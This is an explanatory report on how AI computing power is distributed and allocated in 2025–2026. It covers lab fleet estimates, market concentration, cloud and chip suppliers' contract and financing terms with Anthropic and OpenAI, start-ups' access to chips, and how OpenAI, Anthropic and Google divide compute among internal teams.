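The figure for Anthropic comes from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate it, but Anthropic's cloud spending suggests an even lower figure. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI spent, while 1.4 GW would be about three quarters of OpenAI's power. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. Two Amazon campuses probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e in Trainium chips alone. It also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total above a million H100e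 is plausible.

Anthropic has started to buy its own chips and install them in rented data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, planned to deliver 1 GW of them to Anthropic in 2026, or about 600,000 chips. SpaceX, by contrast, has started to rent out computing power it owns. By mid-2026 it had the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100 chips at its two Memphis sites, but renting one site to Anthropic left about 1.1 million for its own lab.

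### Did the five labs use less than half?

The medians for the five labs add up to 6.13 million H100e. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but some of these were still in transit or waiting to be installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the working total at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two. The five labs' share would be 38% in the first case and 51% in the second.

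The second figure is somewhat too high. If installation takes two quarters, Google and Meta also had fewer working chips than the median estimates, and correcting for that lowers the share to about 47%. But these totals probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including a high estimate of those would bring the share back to about half. So the five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, though their share would be close to half if installation is slow.

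Nobody has a full breakdown of the rest. Epoch AI's list of possible users includes smaller developers of language models, companies running open-weight models (which anyone can download), and those working on recommendation systems, image and video generation, robotics and biology.

### How concentrated is that?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the companies in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000. If the five labs are the whole market, the index is:

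28.45² + 25.84² + 19.42² + 16.26² + 10.04² ≈ 2,220

Five labs of equal size would score 5 × 20² = 2,000 on the index, so about nine tenths of the result comes from the decision to count five companies. Errors in the estimates matter less. The index would be about 2,450 if DeepMind were at the top of its interval and the others were at their medians.

The concentration index changes greatly with the definition of the market. Among all users of AI compute, assuming a total of 16 million H100e, the five labs contribute only about 325 points, and the rest add little unless some of them are also very large. Among owners, the index is at least 1,150. Google's 25% share contributes 625 points, and the other four hyperscalers' combined 46% contributes at least 529 (4 × 11.5², if their shares are equal).

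Treating the five labs as a market is also doubtful for other reasons. The labs sell access to models, not H100e, and a lab that puts most of its chips into research may have a small share of those sales. Customers can also choose models from developers outside the five, including Chinese open-weight models. A startup looking for chips has to deal with the owners, so concentration among owners matters more to it. The labs are also not fully independent, since Anthropic rents chips from Google and SpaceX, which both have competing labs. The 2,220 is best read as a sign that compute is spread fairly evenly among the leading labs.

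### Will two labs take most of the compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 18% of a working total of 16 million. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which their joint share starts at 20% and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. After t years their share would be 20% × (4/3)ᵗ. It would double in ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years and reach 84% after five years, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5 years and about 80%. The formula passes 100% after about 5.6 years, so at least one of the growth rates has to change before then.

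More recent data suggest that the share could double sooner. Li found that the world's stock of AI compute, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If the two labs' compute still quadrupled each year, their share would double in 1.6 years. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put OpenAI's growth in spending at threefold. Newer chips provide more compute per dollar, so the labs' compute could be growing faster than their spending. But Anthropic has also been paying high prices for scarce capacity at short notice, which reduces the compute it gets per dollar. Fourfold annual growth for the two labs combined is a reasonable assumption for now, but not for a five-year projection.

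At first the two labs can grow by taking over chips that others would have used. That gets harder as their share rises, partly because other customers hold much of the existing capacity on long contracts. Eventually the labs could grow only as fast as the industry adds new chips. Epoch AI calculated that sustaining fourfold growth from that point would require AI capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thought this feasible only if AI sharply accelerated the whole economy.

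In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the hyperscalers' spending to grow by about 70% a year. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* reports that the five companies spent $230 billion in the third quarter, 118% more than a year earlier. But all of them except Microsoft now spend more than their operations bring in, so they need outside money to continue. Some of the increase has probably also gone to paying more for memory, which adds no compute.

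The labs' own revenue could fall short first. Anthropic's revenue grew about 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, a third of the previous quarter's growth rate. At 45% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.4-fold in a year, enough to pay for a fourfold increase in compute. If growth slowed much further, Anthropic would have to borrow, sell more shares or expand more slowly.

### Which countries' companies run the compute

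A data centre can stand in one country and belong to a company from another. To map this, Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu of Oxford University searched the customer websites of nine leading cloud providers and found 132 AI computing hubs, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. American companies ran 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* lists the same hubs by location.

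| | Hubs located there | Hubs run by its companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| EU (for operators, Europe) | 27 | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 57 | 0 |

The EU had more hubs than the United States, but foreign companies ran most of them. American companies ran at least 61 hubs abroad. Who runs a hub matters because the operator may have to obey its home government as well as the host country's. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment value.

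The Oxford count treats a small hub and a huge one alike, so it is a poor measure of how much compute each country has. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States, which had only a fifth of the hubs, and about 10% ended up in China. China's 10% is about twice its share in the ownership figures, and smuggled chips could account for much of the difference.

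The count also covers only public clouds, which rent computing power to any customer. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* distinguishes these from government facilities and from private clusters, which companies build for themselves. The evidence therefore doesn't establish GZERO Media's claim that the United States and China control 90% of global computing power. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, makes the more careful claim that companies from the two countries operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. The broader claim may still be roughly right, since the five American hyperscalers alone own 71% of the world's AI compute.

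More than 150 countries had no hub. Brazil was the only country in South America with one, and South Africa the only one in Africa. Some countries had hubs that offered only chips suited to inference, so a developer there who wanted to train a large model in a public cloud had to rent chips abroad, most likely from an American or Chinese company.

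## How chip makers and cloud owners choose their customers

In most markets, suppliers facing a shortage raise prices until enough customers give up. Suppliers of AI compute have raised prices, but they also choose among the customers willing to pay. They favour those who will sign for several years, pay part of the bill in advance or have someone guarantee payment. A supplier may also own shares in a customer, or run an AI lab that competes with it.

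Cloud providers have tightened their rental terms, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Earlier in the AI boom, a small company could rent a cluster of AI chips from Amazon's cloud business without a multiyear contract or a huge upfront fee. As frontier labs took up the available chips, cloud providers began to require multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30% due upfront. They sometimes tell start-ups to find a guarantor, who promises to pay if the start-up can't.

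### Why the highest bid can lose

Data-centre owners often build with borrowed money and need years of rent to repay it, so they care whether a customer will still be in business in three years.

Suppose a start-up offers $3.00 an hour per chip for three years and a large lab offers $2.40. The supplier thinks the start-up has a 70% chance of paying and the lab a 98% chance. For simplicity, assume that a customer who fails pays nothing and can't be replaced. The start-up's offer is then worth 0.7 × $3.00 = $2.10 and the lab's is worth 0.98 × $2.40 ≈ $2.35, so the supplier chooses the lab despite its lower bid.

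If the start-up pays 30% upfront, the supplier keeps $0.90 whatever happens and has a 70% chance of getting the other $2.10. That makes the offer worth $2.37, just enough to beat the lab's. With a completely reliable guarantor, the offer would be worth the full $3.00.

If a start-up defaults during a shortage, the supplier could quickly rent the chips to someone else, so it loses less money. But start-ups are most likely to fail in a slump, when other customers are hard to find.

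Even frontier labs have this problem when they want whole data centres. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* explains that big cloud companies can obtain land, power and buildings on their own credit, while many frontier labs are growing faster than their finances and credit records can support.

### From forecast to delivery

Anthropic plans a large compute contract by estimating what its customers will want and adding the compute it needs to stay at the frontier. It then looks for suppliers, according to its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, in an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Anthropic has bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which reviews the contracts in the company's IPO prospectus.

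The two sides then agree on a contract length, a price and usually a minimum payment. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon work this way. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in a draft prospectus, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

If the data centre doesn't exist yet, the supplier still has to find a site, power, chips and loans after signing the contract. Anthropic's contract with Lambda, a neocloud, is worth about $41.3 billion, but either side can cancel $34.9 billion of it, about 85%, if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on a building in time. Nscale, another neocloud, bills Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Smaller customers run the same risk with less protection. Arcee, a start-up that builds open-source models, had secured money and compute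 from one partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre was late.

Some companies protect themselves by ordering more chips than they need. If ten companies need 100 chips each but order 130, suppliers receive orders for 1,300 chips when buyers need only 1,000. Part of the excess later returns to the market. For example, start-ups have had to resell capacity when the surge in demand they expected didn't come. Over-ordering probably makes the shortage look worse than it is, though nobody has published a good estimate of how much worse.

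### Buying too much or too little

"If you buy too much compute, you go out of business," Rao said. A company that buys too little can't serve its customers and falls behind the frontier. Small differences in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different businesses a year or two later, and Anthropic calls this range of possible outcomes a "cone of uncertainty".

A hypothetical company with sales of $10 billion a year must order its compute 18 months ahead. Each dollar of compute supports two dollars of sales, close to the $2.08 Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026. If demand grows 5% a month, customers will want to spend $24 billion a year by the time the compute arrives. At 8% the figure is $40 billion, and at 11% it is $65 billion. The table shows yearly sales minus the cost of compute, before salaries and other costs.

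| Compute ordered, per year | Demand of $24 billion | Demand of $40 billion | Demand of $65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | +$12 billion | +$12 billion, with $16 billion of sales turned away | +$12 billion, with $41 billion turned away |
| $20 billion | +$4 billion | +$20 billion | +$20 billion, with $25 billion turned away |
| $32.5 billion | −$8.5 billion | +$7.5 billion | +$32.5 billion |

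With the largest order and the slowest growth, the company loses $8.5 billion a year. If it had $20 billion in the bank and sales then stalled, it would run out in less than two and a half years. The smallest order never causes a loss in this example, but if demand grows quickly, the company turns away 63% of its possible sales. Rivals make those sales instead and can spend the money on more compute.

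A right to cancel makes a large order much safer. If the company could drop everything above $12 billion with 90 days' notice, it would lose about $2 billion during the notice period and then be profitable again. Rao said Anthropic builds flexibility into its deals for this reason, and that it plans toward the top of its range.

Most of Anthropic's contracts are much less flexible. In the September draft of its prospectus, the company reported at least $518 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, and said that it either could not cancel about 80% of that or would have to pay regardless of use. The amended prospectus of November 2026 raised the total to $900.9 billion, about half of it due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The part due through 2030 averages roughly $105 billion a year, although payments will start lower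 and rise as suppliers deliver. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at that pace, so its revenue has to grow by more than half to cover the average annual payment.

Anthropic's customers have made far weaker commitments to it than it has made to its suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering customers lower prices in exchange for multiyear contracts with fixed minimums, in effect passing on its suppliers' terms, but by June it had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract.

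### Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Broadcom

Tom's Hardware lists the following terms for five of Anthropic's largest suppliers.

| Supplier | Chips | Amount and term | When can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion, to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract |
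| Broadcom | TPUs, on lease | About $161.2 billion, in five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute and are also its investors, distributors and competitors. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that it would suffer if suppliers curtailed, repriced or terminated its compute. Its long contracts give it some protection. A supplier's remaining power lies mostly in what the contracts don't settle, such as who gets the next generation of chips first and what a renewal costs.

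Anthropic's main threat to its suppliers is that it can place its next order elsewhere, because it runs its models on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips and can move work between them. Rao said this took years of investment, including writing its own compilers, the software that translates programs into instructions for a particular chip. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026) argues that using several suppliers gives the company bargaining power as well as protection against shortages. A lab whose software ran only on Nvidia chips would have much less bargaining power.

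This bargaining power has two limits. Moving work away from Google's chips today would save Anthropic little, since it would still owe Google the minimum. Anthropic's suppliers also overlap more than the table suggests, because Broadcom's leases and Google's contract both depend on TPUs. Including a further $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity planned for 2028 to 2031, TPUs make up just over half of Tom's Hardware's total. A delay in one generation of TPUs would affect all of these contracts.

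Much of this capacity is still to come. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had signed for "multiple gigawatts" of TPUs, to come online from 2027. The Next Web puts the figure at about 3.5 GW, on top of the 1 GW due in 2026. According to InterCapital, Amazon's deal covers up to 5 GW over ten years. That maximum is more than twice the size of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

### Renting from a rival

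In the spring of 2026 Anthropic needed more compute quickly. Demand for Claude Code, its programming tool, had outgrown the company's capacity and was contributing to frequent outages. In May it agreed to rent more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity from its competitor SpaceX. SpaceX could supply it within weeks because its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, was already running.

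The deal has grown quickly. SpaceX's prospectus, excerpted in Willison (2026), gave a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, which made the original total nearly $45 billion. By October the contracts covered more capacity, and Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion. The monthly price would be about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the October figures from Anthropic's prospectus.

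Anthropic was paying a high price to get computing power quickly. The original price of $1.25 billion a month covered about 325,000 chips, according to the German article *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally?*, which works out at about $5.30 per chip-hour. That is more than twice the $2.35 that SemiAnalysis gave for an H100 in March, although the SpaceX fleet included newer and better chips.

Anthropic has committed to only a small part of the $120.5 billion it could pay SpaceX for computing power. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), the periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027, so with 90 days' notice the contracts could end in late April and late June. Even if Anthropic paid the full $3.1 billion every month from December to June, it would pay $21.7 billion, or 18% of the maximum.

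SpaceX can use the same clause to take its chips back. Elon Musk said the deal was short-term "because we might need the compute back" (Malik, 2026, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*). Anthropic would struggle to replace that much capacity in 90 days, since it normally orders more than a year ahead. But SpaceX would lose payments that, at the full rate, would equal 25% to 28% of the revenue it has forecast for the first quarter of 2027. While chips are scarce, SpaceX could probably find other tenants, so its threat to end the deal is stronger than Anthropic's. If rents fell sharply, Anthropic could threaten to leave and ask for a lower price.

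SpaceX chose Anthropic partly for commercial reasons. Its prospectus described the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX had already moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2. Musk's moral judgment of Anthropic, a competitor, also mattered, which would be unusual for a supplier in most other industries. Earlier in the year he had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that he agreed to the lease after spending time with the company's team, when "no one set off my evil detector".

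A company that rents computing power to a rival also has less left for its own models. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, said SpaceX's deal was a blow to the idea that its Grok would remain a frontier model, since a lab trying to stay at the frontier doesn't give up compute. Meta seems to have been more reluctant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, in 2026 to ask for capacity. Meta debated the request and decided against it for now, according to the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources. Anthropic had little to bargain with beyond the rent it was offering, because it had no contract with Meta to enforce or cancel.

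### Suppliers that finance their customers

A chip maker can also help a customer that lenders don't fully trust. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own the site and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia disclosed the limit in a filing with the SEC, the American securities regulator (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*).

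The $105 billion is the most Nvidia could have to pay under the guarantee. If OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia would cover the gap between a guaranteed minimum value for the lease and whatever SB Energy got by reletting or selling the building. If the minimum were $10 billion and reletting brought in $7 billion, Nvidia would pay $3 billion. Nvidia could also take over the lease. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any such payment, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

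According to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026), Nvidia's backing of OpenAI should allow the developer to borrow on better terms. In return, Nvidia becomes the only supplier of AI computing equipment at the Ohio site (Nvidia, 2026). It expects each generation of chips installed in the initial 4.25 GW to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. OpenAI can still threaten to use other chips at other sites, but it has given up most of that leverage in Ohio for as long as the arrangement lasts. Nvidia can also refuse to back the remaining 3.75 GW of the planned campus.

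Critics call such deals circular, because the chip maker's support creates some of the demand for its chips. Nvidia replies that OpenAI will pay the rent itself. That is true as long as OpenAI can pay, but OpenAI is most likely to default during a slump in AI, when the building would also be hard to relet and Nvidia's chip sales would already be falling. When news of the talks emerged in July, the cost of insuring Nvidia's bonds against default made its largest jump within a day since that insurance began trading actively in November. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports that the final guarantee was much smaller than the roughly $250 billion Nvidia had been considering.

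None of the Ohio capacity exists yet. The first 800 megawatts should come online in 2028, and in August the developers had not settled how to finance the project, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026). An earlier deal is a reason for caution. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan for 10 gigawatts of data centres, with up to $100 billion of investment from Nvidia. Fortune (2025) reported that more than two months later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors the two companies still had no definitive agreement. Nvidia has since invested $30 billion in OpenAI, according to the law professor Nikolas Guggenberger in the Los Angeles Times.

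Broadcom has given Anthropic similar help. In a $63 billion deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays the difference, up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $29 billion − $20 billion = $9 billion, and the financiers would lose the other $11 billion.

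TPUs are riskier to guarantee than Nvidia's chips. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA pointed out that fewer customers can use them, so they are harder to lease again. A chip that many companies want is easier to borrow against, which gives Nvidia an advantage even when a rival's chip is just as good.

Broadcom also agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares, to cover lease payments. The notes normally pay 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom could convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price. Google and AMD tie some of their funding to Anthropic's leases or to getting their equipment running. These suppliers can therefore withhold money as well as chips. Anthropic said that selling shares to the public could give it more freedom in choosing equipment and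 funding. But its suppliers AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, with two other chip companies, planned to buy $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic заявила о планах привлечь до $90 млрд на IPO*.

### What is left for start-ups

Start-ups have no chip maker supporting them, and the new contract terms suit them badly. In 2025 a company backed by Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young start-ups, needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and couldn't find a suitable contract. At $2.35 an hour, two months of 120 H100s would cost about $410,000. A two-year contract for the same chips would cost $4.9 million, and a 30% upfront payment would be almost $1.5 million, more than three times the cost of the compute the company needed.

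Some start-ups have turned to less reliable providers with poor security or weak infrastructure. Others rent through brokers such as SF Compute, whose staff search the world for spare chips. They found one set of servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop.

A company that has raised a lot of money can still struggle to decide how much compute to buy. Instinct, which makes an AI assistant, raised $1 billion in September 2026, but it competes with Meta, which owns its data centres. Instinct's chief executive, Noah Shinn, has described struggling over whether to buy enough compute for 100 million users when the company may never have that many. Anthropic faces the same choice but has far more cash and several suppliers willing to finance it.

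Investors have started to help start-ups get chips. Y Combinator launched a cluster for its start-ups in July, and other venture-capital firms reserve chips to rent to the companies they back, or guarantee those companies' contracts. Radical Ventures has a small team that tracks available GPUs and negotiates with neoclouds. The firm sometimes tells suppliers about a start-up before deciding whether to invest, so that capacity will be ready.

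Investors' access to chips helps the companies they pick, and a large investor can make promises to a supplier that a five-person start-up can't. But it also gives those investors some of the cloud providers' power to choose who gets chips. A founder who might once have compared investors on money and terms now has to ask which of them has chips, and a start-up without such a backer has to compete for the remaining supply.

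Start-ups could be among the first to benefit if the shortage eases. Most of them need only small blocks of chips, and rents for those were already falling in November, according to Musk. Lower rents would help less if suppliers still asked for a commitment of several years and a large upfront payment.

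## How AI companies divide compute among their own teams

An AI company has to divide its compute between products and research, and then among its research projects. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the newsletter writer taekim that the company's most intense internal conversations are about who gets compute, because every team has people whose productivity depends on it (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*).

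### Three decisions at OpenAI

Brockman described OpenAI's procedure in a podcast interview that Business Insider reported in October 2025. At the time, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, decided how to split compute between research and applied work, meaning products such as ChatGPT. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the head of research, then divided the research share among projects. A small operations team moved chips around as needs changed. When a new project needed chips, the team took them from projects that were winding down.

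Simo has since left, and by August 2026 Brockman was running day-to-day operations while Altman remained chief executive, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter article that draws on The Verge. CzechCrunch's *V OpenAI roste moc jednoho muže, ale Altman to není* reports that Brockman now oversees both OpenAI's products and its computing infrastructure. He therefore manages both the chips and one of the two sides competing for them, and probably has more say in the split than he had in 2025. Pachocki was still chief scientist in November 2026, so he presumably still helps decide how compute is divided among research projects.

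The split between research and products affects more compute than any other allocation decision. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly equally between R&D and inference in 2025, after R&D took the larger share in 2024. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, so one percentage point represented about 17,000 H100s, which would cost some $360 million a year to rent at $2.35 per GPU-hour. R&D still had more compute than the year before, despite its smaller share, because half of the 2025 fleet was more than twice the entire fleet of about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024.

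OpenAI's researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times story based on interviews with ten current and former employees. In 2024 the company reassessed its regular compute budget every quarter, Fortune (2024) reported. A project that needed steady compute for a year would have faced several of these reviews.

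Executives also decide which kinds of product and research to pursue. In 2026 OpenAI stopped developing video generation. Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company's two highest-priority uses of AI were a personal assistant and a system that carries out hard tasks. OpenAI didn't have enough compute for even those two. A company that strictly followed such a ranking would give no compute to its third priority, however good it was.

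### How Anthropic and Google decide

Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even when that makes customers harder to serve. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment* that each team explains what it would do with compute above that minimum, and the company compares the likely returns. Anthropic can change the allocation fairly quickly because it can run most kinds of work on any of its three types of chip. Rao said that if employees stopped using Claude, the company could use the chips this freed to earn billions of dollars more from customers. It keeps those chips on internal work because it expects faster research to be worth more in the long run.

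Rao described these meetings as collaborative, as a finance chief would be expected to do in public. The minimum he described is more informative. It keeps a surge in customers from taking compute away from model development, but the next Claude model could still take compute from an unusual research project.

Google has to divide its compute among more businesses, since it also runs a search engine, a video site, driverless cars and a cloud business that rents chips to other companies. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026 that he set aside an hour a week to review compute figures for each project and team. Hoodline (2026), citing The Information, reported that Google was also creating executive councils and formal procedures to balance cloud deals, products and long-term research.

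Pichai has said that DeepMind's frontier research gets priority for Google's compute and that the other businesses then plan around forecasts and existing contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). But he also called anything Google has promised a cloud customer "sacrosanct".

The two rules work together only if the compute arrives as planned. Suppose Google expects 100 units of new compute and assigns 45 to DeepMind, 35 to cloud customers under contract and 20 to its own products. If only 90 units arrive, the customers still get their 35, and the missing 10 must come from DeepMind or the products. DeepMind can therefore lose chips even when the plan puts it first. This would help explain a source's complaint to CNBC, as summarised by The Decoder, that Google allocates capacity years in advance but priorities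 can shift with little notice.

### Google Brain's market in credits

Google once let some of its researchers bid for compute. Until 2023 it had two AI labs, DeepMind in London, which was more top-down, and Google Brain, where researchers followed their own interests with little supervision. Each Brain researcher received credits to spend on chips, whose price rose and fell with demand. Two former Google researchers, Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, described the system to Bloomberg in a story that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*. Colleagues pooled credits for bigger experiments, and some used the credits of teammates who were asleep or on holiday.

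A small example shows how such a market works. Three project teams share 90 chips, and each has 400 credits to spend for the week. They need chips in blocks of 30. The table gives the most each team would pay per chip.

| Project | First 30 chips | Next 30 chips |
|---|---|---|
| A: improve the current model | 10 credits | 7 credits |
| B: a quick test | 8 credits | 2 credits |
| C: a new kind of model | 6 credits | 5 credits |

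Only three blocks are available, and the three highest bids are 10, 8 and 7. At a price of 6.5 credits per chip, A buys 60 chips for 390 credits, B buys 30 for 195, and C buys none. Measured by the teams' bids, this division is worth 30 × (10 + 7 + 8) = 750 credits. If a manager had given each team 30 chips, the division would have been worth 30 × (10 + 8 + 6) = 720.

The manager couldn't easily have found the better division by asking the teams, because each has a reason to say that its project is vital and needs more chips. Credits discourage exaggeration, since a team that bids too much this week has less to spend later. B's low bid for a second block shows that it can manage without one. Management can also use the price to track the shortage. If the price climbs for months while the number of credits in circulation stays the same, that is a sign that the shortage is getting worse.

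However, C's bid may understate how much the company would gain from giving it the chips. Suppose C's research, if it succeeded, would also help A and B, making each chip C used worth 15 credits to the company as a whole. C's team would still bid 6, because it counts only its own expected gain. Moving A's second block to C would raise the value of each of those chips from 7 credits to 15, but A would outbid C and keep them. Long-term research often has this problem because its benefits go to many teams and may arrive years after the credits are spent.

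The market also works badly for a company-wide priority. If A needs all 90 chips for one large training run, it has to outbid B for B's first block. A would have to pay more than 8 credits per chip, or more than 720 in total, and it has only 400. The teams could pool their credits, as Brain's researchers did, but then B and C would have to give up their own work for A's model.

Executives can correct both failures by giving C or A more credits, but they then make the largest allocation decision themselves and leave only the details to the market.

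### From many small bets to one large one

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, Google merged its two labs and concentrated on large language models. Google still has a pool of compute for individual researchers, Dai said, but less is available while the company is training a large model. In 2024, one such training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Anson Ho and colleagues estimated, it rises about 1.6-fold in three months, so researchers returning to a paused project could find that others had already surpassed their results.

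The case for allocating compute from the top is that a frontier model needs a very large block of chips for weeks, and only someone who can overrule individual teams can assemble that block. Since the merger, Google has twice returned to the front of the field with models that would have been hard to produce under Brain's market. Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Gemini 4 Argon then beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest public models on several kinds of benchmark in October 2026.

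But when most of the compute follows one plan, a mistake in the plan affects almost everyone. Google fell behind between those two successes, and an unnamed DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the trouble began in the summer of 2025. The engineer said the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, and gave too little priority to coding. A Google spokesperson accepted that its models needed to improve at coding and agentic work.

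Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini, gives a similar account of 2024. He and his colleague Misha Laskin believed that reinforcement learning would drive the next major advances, but Antonoglou felt that Google gave too little compute to post-training, the stage where labs use reinforcement learning. The two left that year to found ReflectionAI. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and reinforcement learning soon became central at every leading lab. Antonoglou was right about the technique, but his start-up now competes with Google, which may affect how he describes the disagreement.

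A credit market might have put more compute into coding or reinforcement learning early on, because a single team convinced of their value could have started the work. It is unclear whether that team could have bought enough chips to change how Gemini developed.

### The disputes at Google

Noam Shazeer helped lead Gemini but could not prevent a cut to one team's compute. Shazeer's note to that team about the cut is the most concrete evidence that compute disputes reached the top of the lab. It is weaker evidence of why Shazeer left for OpenAI soon afterwards. In a public statement quoted by Quartz (2026), Shazeer called leaving a difficult decision and praised the Google team, but did not mention compute. People rarely list grievances in such statements, so the cut may well have influenced the decision, but nobody has shown that it caused the departure.

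Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal allocation process and moves compute to projects he thinks are important, according to the article in Hindustan Times. They also said that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research. If that is accurate, even the head of the lab could not get as much compute as he wanted for that research.

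Brin's interventions could do some good, for instance when a slow committee is holding up a promising project. But they hurt the teams that lose chips and can no longer rely on the plan. Another DeepMind engineer, also unnamed, told Nolan that when something at Google is badly underperforming, the company usually responds with a huge reorganisation and a reallocation of compute.

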